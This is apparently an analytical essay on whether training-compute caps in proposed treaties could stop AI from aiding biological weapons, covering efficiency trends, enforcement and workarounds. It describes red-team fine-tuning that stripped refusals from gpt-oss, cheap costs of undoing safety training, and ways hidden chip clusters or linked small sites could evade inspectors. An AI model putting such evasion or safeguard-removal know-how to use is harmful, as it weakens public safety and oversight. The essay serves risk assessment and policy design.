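A cap could aim to withhold dangerous help from novices or from experts. Bettelheim and Owens report a survey of more than 100 security specialists, 70% of whom thought that AI already makes a biological weapon meaningfully more likely or will within two to three years. The specialists saw the main threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled people and states. Halstead's concern about biological tools is that someone already capable might use them to make something worse than any known pathogen.

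Suppose, for illustration, that 200 untrained people want to carry out an attack and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A model that tripled their chances would add 0.04 expected attacks. Suppose also that five expert teams each have a 10% chance. A model that raised this to only 12% would add 0.1 expected attacks, more than twice as many, and an expert team's attack might well kill more people. If there were 2,000 untrained people instead of 200, however, they would account for more of the added attacks than the expert teams.

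A very small uplift for experts can be important but hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 10% to 12%, a randomised trial would need about 3,800 expert teams in each group. No such trial is possible, so a government that chose the expert criterion would have to rely on specialists' opinions and artificial tasks, as Anthropic does for CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

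The two criteria lead to very different compute ceilings. The estimates below for general models are based on the developers' warnings and assume the training methods in use when each model was released.

| A cap meant to prevent | Ceiling just below, FLOP |
|---|---|
| A general model that might help novices (Claude Opus 4) | 7 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^26 |
| A general model that saves experts substantial time (Claude Mythos Preview) | 6 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 |
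| A general model that can replace scarce experts | Above Anthropic's largest models of mid-2026, by its own assessment |
| A biological model like those behind the designed viruses | About 10^22 |

Concern about AI helping experts raises the cap for general models, because a model has to know more to help someone who already knows a great deal, but lowers it for biological models by a factor of at least several thousand. A single cap therefore cannot work for both, since a universal cap of 10^22 FLOP would prohibit DeepSeek-V3, which used more than three hundred times that much compute, and a universal cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow every biological model in the earlier table.

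A treaty could copy the 2023 order and set two compute limits. But eight H100 chips running at 40% of their peak rate could perform 10^22 FLOP in about five weeks, and MIRI's agreement would leave groups of up to 16 such chips unmonitored. Evo 1 and Evo 2 are already available to download. A legal limit would also need a definition of a biological model that still worked once developers combined sequences and ordinary text in one system. Aguirre's suggestion of regulating a virology system for its subject matter avoids the first problem because it does not depend on counting operations.

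A cap on general models could still affect who uses biological ones. Halstead notes that novices cannot currently use these tools successfully, because doing so takes scientific knowledge and programming skill. A general model could supply both. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who works on biosecurity, told Scientific American that future AI agents might coach non-experts in biological design. If so, a cap on general models would keep some people from using biological tools, even though it could not prevent those tools from being built. It would not hinder trained scientists who can already use them.

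### When the danger includes states

The people with the most expertise often work for governments. Weber told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons. Those governments reject such accusations, and outsiders cannot settle the matter because they have no inspectors to send. If Weber is even partly right, a treaty meant to keep AI from weapons programmes would rely on governments that run such programmes to enforce it.

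Under MIRI's agreement, a Chinese or American government with a secret programme would help decide which biological research counted as medical or defensive. It would also keep the models it had when the agreement began, and its scientists could train a model the size of Evo 1 on a few chips that inspectors would not visit.

Inspectors might not recognise a weapons project even if they found one. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If a programme can hide its purpose from its own staff, a foreign inspector has little chance of discovering it by reading the training code.

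A state might still accept a cap because it would bind its rivals as well. Members could verify a ceiling of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP better than the weapons ban itself, because large training sites are hard to hide. The ceiling could limit how much general models help a state's experts in future. The gain would probably be modest, since those experts already have laboratories, materials and colleagues.

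Weber himself proposes letting only trusted researchers use the most capable models and denying them to scientists from the three countries he names. The United States could try this alone, through its own companies. A compute treaty would need China's agreement, and probably Russia's before long, and neither country has much reason to sign a treaty meant to hold back its own scientists.

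## DeepSeek-V3 and the falling compute needed for a given ability

Even a cap that every state obeyed would weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out less than two years earlier, and DeepSeek-V3 appears to be the better model. A government setting a cap would need to know how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling, but published estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

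### A sixth of GPT-4's compute

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 followed 21 months later with 3.3 × 10^24, which is 6.4 times less. DeepSeek reports that its model performs about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place both of those above the original GPT-4 on a scale that combines 38 tests. If DeepSeek-V3 had merely equalled GPT-4, the compute needed for that level of ability would have fallen by this factor each year:

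6.4^(12/21) ≈ 2.9

Because DeepSeek-V3 is better than GPT-4, the real fall between the two was probably larger.

DeepSeek also compared its model with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, testing both with the same procedure. Llama had come out five months earlier and used more than eleven times as much training compute. The scores below are for the models before post-training.

| Test | Llama 3.1-405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
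|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| Recall of facts (TriviaQA) | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| Recall of facts (NaturalQuestions) | 41.5 | 40.0 |

DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead of Llama in mathematics and programming but level with it at recalling facts, so efficiency gains can be uneven. The published estimates of these gains all come from general tests, and the compute needed for skill in virology may be falling faster or more slowly than those estimates indicate.

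The comparison with Llama also involves only two models, too few to establish a trend. An elevenfold saving in five months would amount to more than 300-fold a year, which is implausible. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* treats DeepSeek-V3 as one example of a long-running trend, not as highly unusual.

### Where the savings come from

DeepSeek-V3 took less compute to train than Llama mostly because of its design. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion, because most of its layers have 256 specialised parts and send each token through eight of them, plus one part that handles every token. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so DeepSeek-V3 needed about an eleventh of the compute.

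DeepSeek also changed the training data, using a larger share of mathematics and programming than it had for its previous model, covering more languages and removing more duplicate material. It also trained the model to predict an additional token beyond the next one. DeepSeek tested this extra task by training two versions of a smaller model on the same data, one with the task and one without. The extra task raised the programming score from 44.5 to 53.7, but the score on exam questions fell from 67.5 to 66.6.

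DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips can process faster than the usual 16-bit ones. This saved time and money but did not reduce the number of operations, which was 3.3 × 10^24, so a compute cap would treat the run the same as a slower one of that size.

Better designs alone probably cannot explain the fall in compute needed for a given ability across the whole field. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho points out that GPT-2 came out almost six years before DeepSeek-V3. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs are not that different. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better data, including text that stronger models wrote.

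His other explanation is that some methods help more as training runs grow. One set of experiments compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for large models, part of the measured progress came from scaling up a few old ideas, and a cap that stopped scaling would also slow efficiency gains. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated their results to runs a hundred thousand times larger. Ho also notes that models have lately improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

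### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The threefold figure that MIRI's drafters cite comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the range as roughly 2 to 6. The 2024 study covered only the main training run, and its data ended before reasoning models appeared.

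Other figures close to three don't confirm this estimate, because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold and a threefold estimate based on the falling price of using models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues arrived at sixfold by a different method. They took families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, and measured how much ability rose with compute alone. They attributed any further improvement in the leading models to better methods. On their scale, ability rose by 0.168 each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7), and better methods added another 0.297 a year:

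e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

The weak point is the figure of 0.168, which is an average over three generations of Llama with four models in each. Using only Llama 2 would give a fourfold fall, and using only Llama 3.1 would give a twentyfold fall. The full range of uncertainty runs from a factor of 1, meaning no improvement, to a factor of 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It is by Aaron Scher, who is also the first author of MIRI's draft agreement. For each level of ability, he measured how quickly the least compute used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall each year, and his weighted average was about 60-fold. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The second came seven and a half months after the first and did better with about a tenth of the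 compute, a rate of about 40-fold a year.

Scher's results for individual levels of ability ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. One commenter called the method unreliable and suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. Taking other studies into account, his best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Despite disagreeing about the method, the two made fairly similar forecasts for the year to September 2026, with Scher predicting a 20-fold fall and the commenter about 13-fold.

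Scher measured how fast others catch up with an ability that already exists. Catching up tends to be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers know the goal is achievable and can train on a stronger model's answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they knew had been trained on such answers. Frontier progress matters more to someone worried about superintelligence, but a cap against weapons is meant to stop people from reproducing a known level of ability, so the catch-up rate is the better guide for it. That rate may overstate the danger, however, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests.

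Ho's more recent best guess, which includes post-training, is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He suggests the exact number is somewhat arbitrary.

### How fast a ceiling goes out of date

Suppose governments set a cap at a tenth of the compute that a dangerous model would need. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the margin disappears after this many years:

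ln 10 / ln g

The table applies this to the estimates. Its last column shows how long a cap of 10^24 FLOP starting in November 2026 would prevent anyone from training a new model as capable as Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 took an estimated 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 150 times the cap, but eighteen months of better methods have already reduced the compute needed to match it.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | A tenfold margin lasts | The cap must halve every | 10^24 FLOP rules out a new Opus 4 for |
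|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 7.6 months | 3.1 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 4.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 3.6 months | 8 months |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 3 months | 4 months |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 2 months | No time |

Even the lowest ceiling in the draft treaties might therefore come too late to prevent another model as capable as Opus 4. The figure for Opus 4 is speculative, though, and the fastest rates of decline in required compute cannot last. Three years of 60-fold annual reductions would cut a requirement of 10^24 FLOP to about 5 × 10^18, which a single H100 could perform in around four hours.

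A cap would need repeated cuts, and the procedures for making them look slow. Under Miotti's treaty, states would review the thresholds at least once a year. At the tenfold annual rate, a cap set correctly at one yearly review would be ten times too high by the next, so states would have to set it ten times lower than they thought necessary at the time. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the cap whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than the previous record. That would base the cuts on evidence, but only after someone had trained the more efficient model. If measurement and negotiation then took six months, the cap would be too high by a factor of 1.7 at the threefold rate and 3.2 at the tenfold rate.

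States could instead agree on a schedule of automatic cuts. This would avoid a new negotiation each time, but they would have to choose the rate in advance, and experts cannot say whether the ceiling should fall threefold or twentyfold a year. The cuts would also soon affect harmless models. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP that fell threefold a year would drop below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 after about a year, and below the compute used for the large version of Evo 2 after about sixteen months.

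### When a site becomes too small to find

A lower cap can also be broken with a smaller site. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute level at which an enforcement method stops working. They expect inspectors to cope with declared sites and newly made chips even under a low cap, because inspectors can track each chip from the factory. The difficulty is with existing chips that someone has hidden.

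An installation of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At the same power per chip, those H800s would draw about 2 megawatts, so a satellite search could easily have missed them.

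The times in this table assume that each chip performs 340 trillion operations a second, the rate DeepSeek achieved.

| H100 chips | Power | Visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for the building | 3 days | 8 hours | 49 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 5 weeks | 3 days | 8 hours |
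| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | 11 months | 5 weeks | 3 days |
| 16 | About 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | 6 years | 7 months | 3 weeks |

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calculated the bottom row's 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP by assuming that the chips run at peak speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives that speed as 15,840 trillion operations a second for 16 chips. DeepSeek got about a third of that speed per chip, and at that rate the run would take almost six years.

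The small groups that MIRI would leave unmonitored therefore threaten its ceiling less than its own figure implies, at least at first. But if the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold each year, a model that required 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began would require 10^22 two years later, and the same 16 chips could train it in three weeks.

Someone could also link many small groups over the internet. MIRI's draft already forbids this, but in April 2026 its staff acknowledged that inspectors who found one small group might be unable to prove it was part of anything larger. They added a limit on the memory an unmonitored group may have. They estimate that cheating would then cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. They expect a secret run at frontier scale to need tens of thousands of sites, any of which a technician might report. A run at a lower ceiling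 would need far fewer sites and people, so a leak would be less likely.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10-megawatt figure rests on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. Informants, sales records and electricity bills can reveal a site that satellites miss. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

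### Restricting research into efficiency

Governments could try to slow the fall in required compute by restricting research. If restrictions reduced the yearly fall from tenfold to twofold, a tenfold margin would last 3.3 years instead of one. MIRI's staff want inspectors to check that any run above 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, uses only methods that existed before the agreement. They admit they are also gambling that illicit discoveries would not make smaller runs dangerous.

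*The Closing Window* argues that a halt of more than a few months would need some restrictions of this kind, and suggests that governments track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project unnoticed. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its classified research too. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers would achieve much less.

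A cap on training compute would not by itself stop algorithmic research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. He concluded that compute limits alone would probably not slow such work dramatically, even if researchers had only eight H100s. MIRI's agreement would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored, so its research rules would have to apply to experiments that no inspector sees.

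The rules would also have to cover data. If Ho is right that better data produced most of the gains, a ban on new training methods would not affect the main source of progress. A ban that included data would restrict ordinary work, such as correcting a collection of scientific papers or removing duplicates, and inspectors would struggle to tell which of these tasks made models more capable in general.

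The restrictions seem out of proportion to the goal of preventing weapons. Someone who fears superintelligence has reason to oppose any method that makes all models stronger, but only a small part of what models can do raises concerns about biological weapons, and the bans would also block methods that make every other use cheaper. It is also unclear how much time the bans would gain, because nobody has measured how much they would slow improvements in efficiency. Koopmanschap and Barten leave that question to future research.

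### A ceiling that only buys time

A cap on training compute can delay dangerous abilities even if it becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose that a dangerous ability would take 100 times as much compute as today's largest run, using today's methods. If the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold each year and the compute needed for the ability fell by a factor of three, the combined effect would equal a 15-fold yearly increase in compute. Without a cap, developers would reach the ability in about 1.7 years. If a cap held runs at today's largest size, they would reach it in 4.2 years through efficiency gains alone, a delay of two and a half years. If the compute needed fell by a factor of ten each year instead, the delay would be about ten months.

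The delay would be longer if some efficiency gains depend on large training runs, as the transformer experiments suggest, and shorter if training compute was about to stop growing anyway. A cap cannot delay abilities that existing models have, unless governments withdraw those models.

The value of a delay of ten months or two and a half years depends on how people use it. Before the next generation of models arrived, researchers could complete another laboratory trial like Active Site's, whose results came out eight months after it began. Governments could strengthen checks on suppliers of biological materials. If neither happened, the cap would only postpone the problem, and developers would have better methods and more chips when it ended. Raising the cap in steps would at least avoid a sudden jump.

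Any cap on large runs can also matter only for a limited time. Ho mentions the worry that, soon after leading models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, novices will be able to afford to train such models themselves. At Grok 4's cost per operation, training Opus 4 would have cost about $150 million. Efficiency gains alone would take a little over six years to bring that down to $150,000 at the rate of threefold a year, or three years at tenfold a year. Novices would also need considerable skill in training models, and would have little reason to acquire it if they could already download and adapt a suitable model.

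## gpt-oss: what fine-tuning, distillation and retrieval add to a model below the cap

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its strongest open-weight model at the time, after testing how much a determined attacker could improve the model's biological abilities. MIRI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow a similar training run, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would not.

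MIRI's figure of 5 × 10^24 FLOP may be about twice the true one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 2.1 million H100 chip-hours for the training run. At the rate DeepSeek achieved, 340 trillion operations a second per chip, the run would have used about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach MIRI's figure, the chips would have had to run at two-thirds of their peak speed, which is unusually high. Both figures fall between the two ceilings.

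### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, but this is a poor measure of risk when anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had expertise in machine learning and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, trained it further in biology and web browsing, and kept the result private.

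OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level for biology. On four sets of biology questions, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. It did better than experts on long written questions about the stages of a weapons effort, where the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. But it remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. On four other tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

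Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not advance them significantly. OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High", and the company released the original model.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so their comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not put back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the main training run, so a better-prepared attacker might have got more from the model.

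The baseline also changed during the work. SecureBio had treated DeepSeek R1 as the best open-weight model available, but the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the danger of judging each release only against a baseline that keeps changing.

### How close the result was

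Three outside reviewers, including METR and SecureBio, made 22 recommendations about OpenAI's methods, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. METR (2025) was satisfied with most of OpenAI's response to its urgent points but objected that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not disclose them.

This secrecy matters because the model was close to OpenAI's "High" threshold. METR pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the classification depended heavily on that one test. Nineteen days before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as "High", although it too had fallen short of experts on that test and SecureBio had found it roughly level with o3. OpenAI could add filters to ChatGPT agent and close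 suspicious accounts, but it could do neither for a downloaded model, which is a reason to be more cautious about gpt-oss. OpenAI's best answer is that similar open-weight models were already available.

OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask whether it should release the model. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR noted that a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which the test did not cover. An attacker could then have a stronger model without paying for the training.

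*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a survey of research needs, supports testing open-weight models after malicious fine-tuning but acknowledges that nobody knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Meta described no such test when it released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, though it reported chemistry and biology scores and rated the risk "moderate or lower". Testing every open-weight model this way would be difficult, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of them and notes the compute needed to fine-tune each one.

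### Fine-tuning

gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, but only 5.1 billion are active for each token. Training it on another billion tokens, several thousand books' worth of text, would take:

6 × (5.1 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP

This takes hundreds of times less compute than MIRI's monitoring level, as did the fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3. At DeepSeek's rate, a single H100 could do it in about a day, which would cost around $50 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

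Fine-tuning takes little compute because the main training run has already taught the model most of what it knows. In OpenAI's test, most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. OpenAI also tried to make the model better at hacking, but the original model never refused those tests and browsing hardly helped. The fine-tuned version improved only slightly, within the margin of error. At least in these experiments, fine-tuning mostly gave access to abilities the model already had.

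That is bad for safeguards but less damaging to the case for a cap. If the main run determines most of what a model can do, limiting that run still limits what an attacker can get from the model. Governments would have to base the cap on what a model can do after someone has removed its refusals, rather than on how it behaves on release. Users can also weaken the refusals by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for their own purposes.

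An attack on the scale OpenAI imagined would be easier to regulate. At $2 per chip-hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP at DeepSeek's rate. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its successes, and this often runs much more slowly. Even at a tenth of DeepSeek's rate, the attack would use six times the compute at which MIRI's monitoring starts. But at the full rate, someone could spend about $16,000 on ordinary fine-tuning before reaching that level.

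### Distillation

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher can supply worked solutions to the problems that are hard for the student, which ordinary text rarely contains. The student therefore benefits from the teacher's large training run, but its own training compute doesn't include that run.

Suppose a developer trains an existing model with 30 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens generated by a teacher model that was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The extra training takes 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is about 1/140,000 of the compute used to train the teacher and below MIRI's monitoring level.

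Meta's Muse Glimmer is an example of distillation. It learned from the outputs of Meta's much stronger Muse Spark, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters and runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would materially contribute to an attack. The table compares both models with Gemma4-31B, which is about the same size as Muse Glimmer. The scores for the two smaller models come from *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card published by the software company Unsloth.

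| Test, score in % | Muse Spark (teacher) | Muse Glimmer (student) | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge related to biological weapons | 88.4 | 86.5 | 85.9 |
| Knowledge related to chemical weapons | 85.6 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| Mistakes in laboratory procedures, multiple choice | 87.3 | 80.2 | 75.8 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 55.7 | 52.3 | 54.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 54.4 | 41.5 | 50.6 |
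| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7 | 37.0 | 43.5 |

Muse Glimmer scores within two points of its teacher on biological knowledge but almost 13 points lower on the Virology Capabilities Test, which requires troubleshooting. A small model can evidently hold many facts and still be much worse than its teacher at working out why an experiment failed. Muse Glimmer's 37% on that test is still well above the 22% that experts averaged in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

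The scores do not show how much of this came from distillation, because Meta did not report results for the same model trained without a teacher. Gemma4-31B, which did not learn from Muse Spark, beats Muse Glimmer on four of the six tests. A "high risk" teacher does not necessarily produce an unusually dangerous student, especially when the developer trains the student mainly for programming and office tasks, but an attacker would choose different training questions.

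### The dispute over Chinese models

Meta distilled its own model, but American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had detected and disrupted such efforts by several developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of design changes, not distillation.

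Outsiders can't tell who is right. The accusers can see the requests their customers send, but they also compete with the companies they accuse and would gain from restrictions on them. Moonshot also has a reason to play down any debt to a rival. Its denial, as Lin reports it, addresses where Kimi K3's gains came from, not whether anyone at the company ever trained on another model's answers. Both sides could be partly right if Moonshot used some distilled data but most of the improvement came from the model's design.

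Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that blocking distillation would affect some Chinese developers sooner, because they use it in post-training for updates between major releases. He expected compute limits to have a major impact on the large training runs behind their flagship models. If so, distillation supplements a large run rather than replacing it, and a cap would still hold back developers who distilled freely. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor quoted in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, called the combination of chip restrictions and measures against distillation a short-term "total lockdown". His remark suggests that the industry values distillation, but it does not separate the effect of distillation from that of chips.

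Distillation also depends on having a more capable teacher model. If a cap had taken effect before anyone trained a model with dangerous abilities, no student model could have acquired them through distillation. A cap introduced now would come after Muse Spark and Claude Mythos Preview, and MIRI's agreement would let people keep using both. Student models could still catch up with those two, but distillation alone would be unlikely to take them much further.

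### Retrieval

Retrieval adds knowledge without changing the model, and none of the computation it uses counts as training. A search program supplies relevant passages from the web or a private collection, and the model reads them. Reading takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so gpt-oss could read a 10,000-token scientific paper with about 10^14 FLOP, which would take one H100 a third of a second.

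Retrieval helps more when the model lacks information. With tools, which can include web search and a programming environment, gpt-oss's score rose from 14.9% to 19.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. On graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching, it rose only from 80.1% to 80.9%. ChatGPT agent's advantage over o3 on tasks that involved combining many documents fits this pattern. Retrieval can't supply a technique that nobody has written down, and a model that reasons badly may choose the wrong paper or misapply what it finds.

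Other uses of computation after training can also fail to help. Wallace and colleagues had many copies of the fine-tuned model answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer, but scores did not improve. This is weak evidence against assuming that a model below a cap can always make up the difference by using more computation on each answer.

A cap could account for retrieval only by being set lower, based on what models can do with search tools. Governments could restrict access to a few especially dangerous documents, but an attacker who already had copies could run both the model and the search program on a private computer.

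### What a treaty could count or forbid

Aguirre's proposal would add the teacher's training compute to the student's. In the invented example above, the student's total would rise to just over 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a cap of 10^26 FLOP would prohibit it. Counting the teacher's compute better reflects where the student's abilities came from, but it would treat a student that learned only to summarise legal contracts the same as one that learned virology.

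The rule would also need a threshold for how much a teacher model must contribute before its compute counts. Without one, the rule could add GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to the total of almost any new language model, because the web now contains so much AI-written text. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would then ban nearly all new language models. A treaty might set the threshold at, say, 1% of the training text, but a small set of well-chosen answers can teach a model a lot, and a developer could stay under the threshold by adding more ordinary text. Inspectors would also have to establish who or what wrote the text. MIRI concedes that even the basic rules for counting FLOP need more work.

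Limiting post-training compute has the opposite weakness, because it covers large projects but misses small ones. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would let someone train gpt-oss on about 3 trillion more tokens, far more than specialised fine-tuning needs. Lowering the limit to 3 × 10^19 FLOP would catch the billion-token example, but inspectors would have to monitor anyone who could use a single H100 for a day.

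Restricting the release of weights would deal with fine-tuning more directly. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can inspect the examples customers use for fine-tuning and withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. It can also limit distillation by checking who its customers are and watching for suspicious patterns of requests, though the accusations against Moonshot suggest that some attempts make substantial progress before anyone stops them. The restriction would disadvantage people who need a model they can run privately or cheaply, such as clinics in poor countries, which OpenAI emphasises as users of gpt-oss.

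Governments could instead require a worst-case test before release and use a compute threshold to decide which models need one. At $2 per chip-hour, training gpt-oss cost about $4.2 million, so a test with a million-dollar computing budget would add roughly a quarter to that cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, it would add 1%. Regulators would need to publish which test results would block a release, which OpenAI has not done for its own tests. They would also need to act soon, since Constellation Research reports that Meta plans to release Muse Spark 1.2 openly. That model is closely related to the one Muse Glimmer was distilled from, so an attacker who could download it would have little use for Muse Glimmer.

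## Kimi K3 and other downloadable models as the baseline for judging a cap

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. A cap on training compute cannot recall Kimi K3 or any other model that people have already downloaded, so it can only prevent the extra help with weapons that stronger models would give.

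### The strongest open-weight models and their biology tests

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. At half a byte each, they would fit on a two-terabyte portable drive. Running the model takes a server with several advanced chips, which an attacker could rent. Miotti's treaty would require everyone to delete such a model, but inspectors could not search every drive.

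Kimi K3's main open-weight rivals are also Chinese: GLM-5.3 from Zhipu, MiMo-V2.6-Pro from Xiaomi and the DeepSeek V4 family. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger version of K3, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the new model beat MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a recent DeepSeek V4.1 model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability.

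The widest published comparison of open-weight models on biology comes from a competing developer, Reflection. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the results of SecureBio's tests, which Reflection ran on its own open-weight model, Beam, and 12 others. The last column below shows the scores of Meta's closed model Muse Spark for comparison.

| Test, score in % | Expert reference | Kimi K3 | Best of the 13 | Muse Spark |
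|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33 | 59.3 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) | 54.4 |
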